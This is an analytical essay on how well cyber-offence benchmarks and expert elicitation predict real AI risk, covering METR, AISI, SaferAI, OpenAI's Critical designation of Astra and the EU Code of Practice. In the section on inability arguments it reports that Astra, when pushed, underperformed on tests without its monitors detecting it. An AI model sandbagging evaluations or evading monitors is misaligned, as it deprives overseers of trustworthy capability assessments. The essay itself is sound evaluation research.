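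Both METR and AISI have few long tasks. AISI has six that would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest taking 12 hours. METR's enlarged suite has 31 such tasks, none longer than 30 hours, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest.

Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's long tasks on every attempt. If those tasks were a random sample, a model that could solve only 61% of such tasks would still have about a 5% chance of solving all six, so Mythos Preview could still fail a fairly large share of other long tasks. AISI also cannot tell how quickly the model's success rate would fall on tasks longer than 12 hours.

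The human times are also uncertain. METR found that 80% of individual timings were within about a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. The longest tasks in a suite are probably shorter than they appear, because the highest values in noisy data tend to be overestimates. This would make the estimated horizons of the strongest models too long.

### When tasks are related

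Forty tasks provide less information than they seem to if many of them test nearly the same thing. METR groups similar tasks into families. One family consists of making crossword puzzles of different sizes, and a model that can make one can probably make another.

Suppose that a set has $n$ tasks in families of $m$ tasks each, and that results within a family have a correlation of $\rho$. If a single task's result has variance $s^2$, the variance of a family's total is

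$$m s^2 + m(m-1)\rho s^2 = m s^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

The first term is what independent tasks would give, and the second comes from the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of related tasks. The variance of the average score is therefore $1+(m-1)\rho$ times as large as it would be with independent tasks. Dividing the number of tasks by this factor gives the number of independent tasks that would carry the same information:

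$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 40 tasks in eight families of five and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3. The 40 tasks carry the information of about 13 independent ones. If a model scores 50%, the standard error rises from

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{40}} \approx 0.08 \qquad\text{to}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{3 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{40}} \approx 0.14$$

or from 8 percentage points to 14. The approximate 95% interval then runs from 23% to 77%, instead of from 35% to 65%.

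Adding more tasks of the same kinds hardly helps. If the evaluator doubles every family to ten tasks, the 80 tasks provide about as much information as 15 independent ones. Eight families with this correlation can never provide more than 8/0.5, or 16, independent tasks' worth of information, however many tasks each family has. Writing eight new families of five tasks instead would double the effective number of tasks, to about 27.

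This correction applies if the eight families stand for many others that the evaluator hasn't tested, as the families in a set of attack tasks almost always do. If the eight were the only kinds of attack that existed, the evaluator could treat them as strata, and a correlation caused by differences between them wouldn't add any error.

METR allows for related tasks in two ways. First, it weights each task by $1/\sqrt{n_f}$, where $n_f$ is the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a single unrelated task, instead of 16 times. Second, to estimate the error, Kwa and colleagues drew families at random with replacement, then drew tasks from those families and attempts from those tasks, and recalculated the horizon. They repeated this 10,000 times. The spread of the results includes the effect of related tasks even if $\rho$ is unknown.

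AISI uses a similar method, but its published description mentions only tasks and attempts, not families. If some of its tasks are closely related, its intervals may be too narrow. No method of this kind can account for families missing from the suite, since it can only resample tasks the suite contains.

Unrepresentative tasks distort comparisons between models less than they distort each model's estimated time horizon. If a suite happens to contain easy tasks, every model's horizon goes up together. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend than in the horizon of any particular model.

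### Separating the model from the scenario

When two models score differently, the evaluator would like to know whether one is better in general or just better suited to the tasks. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a book in 1972, is a way to find out. It divides the variation in scores among its sources. For a set of models that all attempt the same scenarios, the score of model $m$ on scenario $s$ is

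$$Y_{ms} = \mu + M_m + S_s + (MS)_{ms}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $M_m$ is how much better than average the model is across scenarios, and $S_s$ is how much easier than average the scenario is across models. The last term is the interaction, which is what remains when a model does better or worse on a scenario than the first three terms predict. An easy scenario raises every model's score equally and leaves the ranking alone. A large interaction means that the ranking depends on which scenarios the evaluator picked.

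*Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a 2026 Stanford course project by Ho, applied the theory to authorized hacking. Ho gave four small models 30 minutes to attack a business website and 30 minutes to attack a simulated water-treatment plant. The main scores measured how safely the models worked, such as whether the website stayed up and whether the models exposed private data. Differences between models accounted for 75.0% of the variation, the interaction between model and scenario for 22.2%, and differences between scenarios for 2.8%.

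From these components one can estimate how reliably a given number of scenarios would rank the models:

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_{MS}/k}$$

where $\sigma^2_M$ is the variance due to the model, $\sigma^2_{MS}$ is the variance due to the interaction and $k$ is the number of scenarios. A value of 1 would mean a perfectly reliable ranking. Ho's two scenarios give 0.87, and a single scenario would give 0.77.

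These numbers are very rough because they come from only eight runs. Each model attacked each scenario only once, so the interaction also includes luck. Two of the four models had identical safety scores in both scenarios, having found at most one flaw in each, so some of the variation between models is a difference between models that did a lot and models that did very little.

Ho didn't analyse hacking ability this way but did report how many flaws each model found. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found 8 of 11 on the website and Claude Haiku found 7. At the water plant, Haiku found 8 of 10 and GPT-5.1 Codex Mini only 2. The same calculation on these results attributes about 60% of the variation to the model and 40% to the interaction, so an evaluator would need about six scenarios to reach a $G$ of 0.9. Ho warns against treating the results as a ranking and recommends a larger set of scenarios, including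 cloud systems and company networks.

The theory treats the scenarios as random draws from a larger collection, but evaluators nearly always choose theirs. A high $G$ shows that the ranking would probably hold on more scenarios of the same sort, but not that these scenarios resemble real attacks.

### Predicting unseen tasks

If a set of tasks represents a wider class, results on the set should predict results on other tasks in that class. METR tests this within its own suite. For each model, it removes one family of tasks, fits the curve to the rest, predicts the model's success on the missing family and compares the prediction with the actual results. It repeats this for every family. Removing whole families matters because the prediction would be too easy if tasks closely related to the missing ones stayed in the data.

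METR used this test to choose between different kinds of curve. The curve that predicted best had the same steepness for every model, which suggests there wasn't enough data to estimate each model's steepness separately. But the task family left out always comes from METR's own suite. If the whole suite is cleaner than real work, predictions that are accurate within the suite can still be wrong for real work.

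Kwa and colleagues also ran a small test on real work, using five recent problems in METR's own code. Agents did worse than the maintainers' working times would have predicted. One problem took a maintainer less than five minutes and an outside contractor 93 minutes, but no model solved it in 30 runs. Contractors generally took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers because they didn't know the code, and the models' performance was consistent with the contractors' times.

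So whether the prediction succeeds depends on whose time the evaluator uses. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a time horizon to the work of somebody with little context, such as a new employee. The same problem would arise in hacking, where an attacker who has spent months inside a network could do in minutes what would take an equally skilled newcomer hours. A time horizon based on newcomers would be the wrong guide to whether a model could replace that attacker.

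In dangerous-capability evaluations, results on old tasks have often been poor predictors of results on new ones. Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of Google DeepMind's first hard challenges but none of the harder ones that followed. Mythos Preview solved all of AISI's long hacking tasks but completed The Last Ones in only 6 of 10 attempts. The later tests were deliberately harder, so these comparisons don't prove that the first sets were unrepresentative of their own class of tasks.

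The most convincing test is a prediction that the evaluator writes down beforehand. For example, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, and it was wrong. Evaluators could routinely publish a predicted success rate for each model before they run it on a new range.

### Predicting real outcomes

Even accurate predictions of how a model will do on new tests may be of little use in estimating harm. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that many evaluations treat success on a task as direct evidence of risk, when it is only part of what a risk assessment needs. An assessor has to identify a hazard and estimate how often it will occur and what its consequences will be. A benchmark identifies the hazard and measures whether a model can do the task. How often attackers use the model also depends on whether it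 saves them money, lets them reach more victims, requires less skill or helps them avoid detection. The consequences depend on who the attackers are and whether the model lets them do anything new.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Several studies had found that models write effective phishing emails, and ChatGPT became available in November 2022. Yet the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing attacks in 2023. An industry group saw attacks fall sharply after a service that gave away free web addresses closed. They infer that writing the email was probably not what limited attackers, though they accept that slow adoption could also explain the figures. The counts also don't measure how often each email succeeded, which better writing would be expected to increase.

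The tests may also have measured the wrong skill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite the researcher Cormac Herley, who argued that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a benchmark that rewards convincing emails poorly matches what those scammers want, however carefully its designers sampled the emails.

Capability is still a necessary input, since attackers can't cause harm by having a model do something it can't do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda don't dispute this. They make benchmark performance the first component of their own estimate of frequency, but argue that it isn't enough on its own.

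I think the reply is right, but it depends on the tasks being representative. Failing a test rules out a risk only if the test measures the ability attackers need. A model that failed to write elegant emails could still be very useful to the scammers Herley describes.

Realistic tests can have gaps too. Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 questions an attacker might ask an AI assistant and matched them to ATT&CK, but none concerned initial access, resource development or lateral movement. They found that models usually answered and were moderately accurate, and they judged the risk from attackers using models this way to be moderate.

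Their evidence about adoption dates from early 2025 or before. Later that year, Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign in which at least one capable group had used a model for far more than writing emails. This weakens any suggestion that attackers aren't interested in using models, but evaluators still can't tell from a model's test scores how many attackers will use it.

Comparing scores with recorded harm would be the most direct check, but the result would be hard to interpret. Developers put the strictest safeguards on their most capable models, so a high-scoring model might cause less harm than a weaker one that anyone can download. Records of attacks are also incomplete. Scores could therefore correlate weakly with harm even if the tasks were representative.

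Authorized attacks on real systems avoid much of this difficulty, because the evaluator controls who uses the model and sees every result. Wang and colleagues took a small step in this direction when they compared two models' CyberGym scores with the vulnerabilities the models found in current software. Ho describes another study, ARTEMIS, which tested AI agents alongside human professionals in a live enterprise environment. To test representativeness properly, an evaluator would have to predict a model's success rate from its benchmark scores and then try the model on a random sample of consenting companies. The companies that consented might be better defended than the rest, so the evaluator would also need to compare their defences with those of companies that refused.

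## From solved tasks to risk estimates and safety thresholds

Without a trial of that kind, someone has to judge what a test score means for real attacks. Experts can estimate how much a model with a given score would help an attacker. Developers can decide in advance which level of ability requires stricter safeguards, then judge whether a model has reached it. Both approaches use solved tasks as evidence of what a model can do.

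### First solve time

A solved task is a useful marker only if people know how hard it is. Cybench's designers measured difficulty by first solve time, the time the fastest human team took in the original competition. An evaluator can then rank the tasks by this time and describe a model by the hardest one it solves. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls first solve time a strong indicator of difficulty for models, because a model that solves a task with a long first solve time rarely fails those with short ones.

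The result depends on who runs the test. In Cybench's original tests, no model working without hints solved a puzzle with a first solve time of more than 11 minutes. When AISI tested some of the same models with its own supporting software, every model reliably solved at least 11 of the 14 puzzles with first solve times of up to 32 minutes.

A long first solve time doesn't always mean that a puzzle is difficult. Some puzzles take a long time because they are tedious, which slows a model much less than a person. Others depend on an obscure fact that a team may spend hours looking for, while a model trained on it may solve the puzzle at once.

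First solve time also measures the fastest team rather than an average one, so it depends on how many teams enter. If $F(t)$ is the chance that a team finishes within time $t$, the chance that none of $n$ independent teams has finished by then is

$$(1-F(t))^n$$

Suppose teams' times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of four hours and about two-thirds of teams between two and eight hours. The fastest of ten teams will typically finish in about 85 minutes, and the fastest of 100 teams in about 44. Cybench's puzzles come from four competitions, so two puzzles with the same first solve time may differ in difficulty if one competition attracted more or better teams. This problem affects METR's time horizons less because METR doesn't use only the fastest person's time.

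### SaferAI's pilot

Murray and colleagues tried to turn first solve times into probabilities in a pilot study that SaferAI published in March 2025. They imagined a criminal group attacking a company in the S&P 500 index. The group gets in with targeted phishing emails, installs malware, spreads through the network and steals data or money, or collects a ransom. With six components, the expected damage per year is

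$$R = N \times a \times p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of groups that attempt this, $a$ is the number of attempts per group per year and $D$ is the damage from a successful attack. The three probabilities are the chances of getting in, of developing and deploying the malware, and of then achieving the goal. Each applies to groups that have completed the earlier steps.

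The experts estimated only $p_2$. For each of five Cybench puzzles, they had 15 minutes to read a description, write down an estimate, discuss it and revise it. They had to assume that the puzzle was the hardest the model could solve and that the group had full access to the model, so the estimates don't account for safeguards. Murray and colleagues gave them a baseline of 25% for a group without AI, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study.

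| Puzzle | First solve time | What the solver does |
|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 min | Analyses a malicious script |
| Network Tools | 42 min | Finds and exploits a memory flaw |
| Unbreakable | 123 min | Gets a command past restrictions on input |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 min | Exploits the way a program loads stored data |
| Frog WAF | 330 min | Gets past a web firewall to run code |

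None of these puzzles requires the solver to write malware. The closest is the malicious script, which is also the easiest, so the experts had to infer the ability to write malware from several other skills.

They estimated that models of the time raised the group's chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65%. If nothing else in the formula changed, expected damage would rise by 20% to 40% with the models of the time and by 60% to 160% with the stronger model. But other parts of the formula probably would change, since malware that is easier to make might attract more attackers.

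Of the 20 experts invited to produce these numbers, nine attended and two of those left after an hour. Murray and colleagues then excluded two more who had misunderstood the question, which left only five complete sets of estimates.

The five experts also worked in two separate groups, which disagreed. Group A thought many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought real malware development involves many connected problems, so skill at isolated puzzles would help only a little. For the 42-minute puzzle, Group A's final estimates averaged 42% and Group B's averaged 28%. Members of each group revised their estimates after talking to each other, so the results are closer to two independent opinions than to five. One participant in Group B, for example, went from 75% to 30% for the easiest puzzle.

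Murray and colleagues conclude that building more capture-the-flag challenges won't settle this disagreement. They recommend uplift studies, which compare how well people perform with and without a model, as Hong and colleagues did in the laboratory.

The experts also asked whether each puzzle represented all puzzles with the same first solve time. Their estimates suggest it may not. Unbreakable took the fastest team about three times as long as Network Tools, but the average estimate stayed at about 35%. One expert lowered their estimate from 45% to 40% because the slower puzzle seemed more tedious and less creative. Another puzzle with a first solve time of about 123 minutes might have produced a different estimate, but we can't tell how different with only one puzzle at each difficulty.

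Two other details of the pilot may have affected the estimates. The experts weren't sure whether the model could solve each puzzle reliably or had solved it only once, and they made different assumptions about this. They also saw the puzzles in order of difficulty, and some felt this pushed them to raise their estimate each time.

The method also has a ceiling. Once models solve all of Cybench, the pilot's estimates remain at 40–65% however much models improve.

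### Nine scenarios and simulated experts

In a December 2025 study of nine attack scenarios, Murray and colleagues used tasks from Cybench and BountyBench as markers. Their estimates covered the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, as well as the chances of success. Nine cybersecurity experts gave two rounds of estimates for one scenario, with a discussion in between. For the other eight, the team used language models in place of the experts, and one human expert checked the models' answers for implausible values.

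The team simulated the damage separately from each expert's estimates and then pooled the results. This matters because an expert who expects AI to have a large effect on one factor may expect the same for the others. Suppose one expert thinks AI doubles each of three factors and another thinks it changes none of them. The first expects 8 times the baseline damage and the second expects no change, so the average is 4.5 times the baseline. Averaging their answers factor by factor would give $1.5^3$, or about 3.4 times.

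In seven of the nine scenarios, the models of the time increased the estimated risk. A model that reliably solved every task in both benchmarks would increase it significantly further. The human experts disagreed more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage than about probabilities, and their estimates varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder. So the estimates are least certain for the most capable models.

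The simulated experts' probabilities closely matched those of the human experts. But the simulated experts often predicted much smaller increases in damage and in the number of attackers and attempts, so they estimated a lower total risk. They were also more certain than the human experts, especially about highly capable models. Their certainty shouldn't increase confidence in the estimates, since language models may agree because they learned from similar data.

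The benchmarks also match some scenarios better than others. Solving cryptography puzzles and exploiting software flaws are fairly relevant to data theft, but neither benchmark tests persuasion, which is central to the scenario of social engineering and business email fraud. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could see exactly where they disagree.

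### OpenAI's Critical threshold

Most developers define levels of dangerous ability and adopt stricter safeguards when a model reaches one, rather than estimating harm in this way. Murray and colleagues object that nobody can know how much the safeguards reduce the risk unless someone measures it.

OpenAI calls its highest level for cyber-offence Critical. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. On 1 September, it designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first OpenAI model to receive that rating.

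A model is Critical if, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws and develop working exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can plan and carry out a complete, novel attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI doesn't specify which condition Astra met, but in its summary it refers to finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems", which is close to the wording of the first condition.

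OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which required it to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected that recall had inflated the score. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then remembered a different one from 2024 and exploited that. OpenAI therefore assembled 20 V8 flaws that had become public after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws while working on them.

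Sandbox Bench consists of 22 challenges based on software like that in OpenAI's own systems. All but one of the flaws in these challenges were unknown to the software's makers. Astra solved 10 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. But this software is only the first layer of protection, inside others such as hardened virtual machines, and OpenAI doesn't depend on it to keep its systems secure.

The most direct evidence came from tests on widely used products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 subagents (copies working on parts of the task). They supervised it for safety and checked its results but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The experts then realized that this version lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt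 its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took under 12 hours to find flaws in the core of a hardened operating system and use one to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

| Wording | Evidence | What OpenAI had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| "Many" | One browser and one operating system, plus weaker evidence from other tests | Whether to count products or the machines that run them |
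| "Hardened" | The browser's official release and a hardened configuration of the operating system | Which defences a system must have |
| "Critical systems" | Widely used software | Whether a browser counts, or only systems such as those that run power stations |
| "Without human intervention" | The experts gave no technical guidance | Whether noticing the missing protections and requesting another attempt counts as intervention |

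Two successes are little evidence about a large class of systems. If Astra could break into only 22% of hardened products, it would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding against two chosen at random. OpenAI also chose the targets itself. It says they included a browser and an operating system, so Astra may have tried other targets and failed. On the other hand, "many" doesn't mean "most", and a model that could break into 22% of hardened products would threaten a very large number of computers.

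"Hardened" is even more difficult to apply. AISI uses the word for networks with active monitoring and staff who respond, but nobody was defending OpenAI's test browser against Astra. OpenAI's experts also started with a version that lacked some protections, and realized this only after the attack succeeded. If "hardened" referred to a published list of defences, the experts could have checked the browser against that list before the test.

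### Does Irregular's finding conflict with the designation?

Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets" in its own tests of Astra. OpenAI included this finding in its system card, along with Astra's failure on all seven Elite challenges.

Both sets of results can be correct because the tests differed. OpenAI's test required Astra to get out of the browser's sandbox, which Irregular had switched off in its own browser challenge. OpenAI also gave the model a long time and many subagents for a single target, and Irregular's report doesn't state how much effort the model could spend on each challenge.

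Seven failures also don't show that Astra can't break into the hardest targets. If it could solve 35% of such challenges, the chance that it would fail seven independent ones is

$$0.65^7 \approx 0.05$$

or about 5%. Irregular's finding is therefore compatible with a substantial ability against targets of this kind.

The conflict is about the word "many". If "hardened" in OpenAI's threshold means what Irregular means by "fully hardened", the public evidence is one or two successes by OpenAI's count and none by Irregular's, which supports "some" better than "many". If "hardened" includes ordinary, up-to-date products, Irregular's 86 solved challenges probably include many examples. Irregular's report doesn't define "fully hardened", so outsiders can't tell which reading is closer to OpenAI's.

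The designation was still reasonable, because missing a Critical model is worse than wrongly calling a model Critical. A wrong designation delays a product and makes some legitimate work harder, but if OpenAI misses a Critical model, it may release a dangerous model with safeguards that are too weak. OpenAI had already begun to tighten security in August, when it only suspected that Astra might qualify. But a vague threshold can also help a developer that wants to avoid a designation. The developer could point to seven failures on Elite challenges and argue that the model can't defeat hardened targets.

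Numerical thresholds leave less room for this but still require judgement. On a test of practical knowledge about biological threats, OpenAI uses an expert score of 80% as an indicative threshold for its High level of biological capability, one level below Critical. Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly but refused many others. Its score is 90% if refusals count as correct answers, so whether it exceeds the threshold depends on what the evaluator assumes it would have answered.

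### When failure counts as evidence of safety

OpenAI needed evidence of a capability to designate Astra as Critical, whereas a developer who wants to show that a model is harmless has to argue from the model's failures. Goemans and colleagues call this an inability argument, which claims that the model is too weak to cause unacceptable harm even without safeguards.

The argument works only if a dangerous model would probably have passed the test. Let $D$ mean that the model is dangerous and $F$ that it failed. By Bayes' theorem,

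$$P(D \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(F \mid D)\,P(D) + P(F \mid \text{not } D)\,P(\text{not } D)}$$

Suppose evaluators put the chance that a model is dangerous at 20% before the test, and a harmless model always fails. If a dangerous model would fail only 5% of the time, a failure lowers that chance to about 1%. If the tasks are so hard that a dangerous model would fail 80% of the time, a failure lowers it only to about 17%. Extreme tasks are therefore a poor basis for an inability argument, even though success on them is impressive.

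Goemans and colleagues divide the argument into claims that evaluators can check separately. The main ones about the tasks and the tests are these:

| Claim | Possible evidence | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy tasks match the steps of the real attack or predict success at them | Expert opinion and experiments | Skills that look weak separately may be dangerous together |
| The pass mark separates harmless help from dangerous help | Trials of people at different skill levels, without the model | Volunteers lack the motives and constraints of attackers |
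| The tests cover the ways an attacker might use the model | Expert review | Evaluators test the model as a chatbot, but attackers build an agent |
| The recorded results are correct | Independent review | A technical fault causes failures |
| Evaluators tried hard enough | Better prompts, added tools and further training on similar tasks | Attackers have better data or unpublished techniques |
| The model did not fail on purpose | Further training, and comparison with the trend for similar models | The training uses poor examples and doesn't bring out the ability |

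In Goemans and colleagues' main example, the developer has to show that the model can't raise people with technical skills but no security training to the level of security apprentices. Suppose that the untrained group scores 10% on a set of tasks and the apprentices score 40%. A model that helps the untrained group score 35% would pass, even though it more than triples their score. The developer therefore has to explain why help below the apprentices' level is acceptable, and why scores on these tasks correspond to skill in real attacks.

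Goemans and colleagues also assume, without offering evidence, that only the tasks and the pass mark matter in the proxy test, and that a test could miss an ability only through lack of effort or deliberate failure.

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as simply true or false, but they suggest that developers could assign probabilities instead. If all eight claims are 95% likely to be true and independent, the chance that all of them hold is

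$$0.95^8 \approx 0.66$$

or 66%. Without independence, it could be anywhere from 60% to 95%. This is the chance that the argument works, not the chance that the model is safe, because a model can be harmless even if the argument for its safety is flawed.

In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought models were very unlikely to be able to fail a test deliberately to deceive evaluators. But OpenAI found that when it pushed Astra to underperform on tests, Astra could do so without its monitors detecting it. This doesn't show that Astra would underperform on its own initiative, and OpenAI reports that it breaks safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, developers can no longer dismiss the possibility by assuming that models lack the skill.

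For Astra, OpenAI no longer argues that the model is incapable of cyber-offence, but that its safeguards are strong enough. It has also retired its own capture-the-flag tests and CVE-Bench because models now solve nearly all of their tasks, so the results can't be used to show that a model lacks dangerous capabilities.

Inability arguments still matter in biology. In one test, a model receives laboratory measurements for about half of a set of variants of a human protein and must predict the rest. Astra scored 0.40, below OpenAI's preliminary threshold of 0.60. OpenAI argues that this problem is more constrained than designing something new, so a low score may indicate that the model lacks Critical abilities. This reasoning is sound if a model that could do the harder design work would also do well at this prediction. OpenAI based the threshold on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside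 experts, and acknowledges that it is difficult to set.

Goemans and colleagues disagree with SaferAI about whether to put a number on the overall risk. They set a qualitative limit, "no unacceptable cyber risk", because they think connecting test results to a numerical limit would suggest more precision than anyone can achieve. SaferAI's researchers think even very uncertain numbers make disagreements easier to find and resolve. The experts in SaferAI's pilot disagreed widely, which supports Goemans and colleagues on precision. But the pilot also showed what the experts disagreed about, which a phrase like "unacceptable risk" would have hidden.

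### What the EU's Code requires

Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) observed that the European Union was the only jurisdiction to require evaluations of general-purpose AI models, but that no standards existed for the quality of those evaluations. They proposed four standards: internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, includes all but portability.

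The Code is voluntary, so developers can sign it to comply with the EU's AI Act or show compliance by other means. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them starting a year later. The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's lead drafters say they expected it to cover about 5 to 15 companies.

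The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits the companies that sign it to ensuring that their main evaluations have external validity. This means the evaluations are suitably calibrated for the results to be used as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". A company may demonstrate this by documenting the test environment, its diversity, and how it differs from the real world. The Code gives these only as examples and allows different evidence for different risks.

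The definition doesn't require a company to specify a target population, take a random sample of tasks, weight its results or check its predictions against a new set of tasks. AISI's published list of differences between Zero Energy and real networks is the kind of documentation the Code describes. But the list doesn't show how much each difference changes a model's chance of success, so two companies could document the same differences and draw opposite conclusions. The Code gives many more examples for internal validity, including large enough samples and repeated runs, but repeated runs on one network don't show whether the result applies to others.

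The Code's requirements on effort are more specific. Evaluators must be at least as capable as relevant attackers of getting good results from a model, and they must test it with the kinds of tools its users are likely to have. They also need enough time, and the Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. These rules address two of Goemans and colleagues' claims, that evaluators tried hard enough and that the tests covered realistic uses.

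The Code also describes some attackers in much more detail than OpenAI describes its hardened targets. It defines a non-state threat as an operation roughly comparable to one by ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, with their own attack infrastructure but no existing access to the target. OpenAI could similarly define "hardened" as able to withstand an operation of that size.

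During development, companies can run simpler tests that don't need external validity, but they must complete the full process at least before they put a model on the market. A company also doesn't need outside evaluators if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher, within a negligible margin of error, on suitable lightweight benchmarks. If those benchmarks don't test the ability that has improved, the scores won't reflect the improvement. The Code reduces this risk by also requiring that the company foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.
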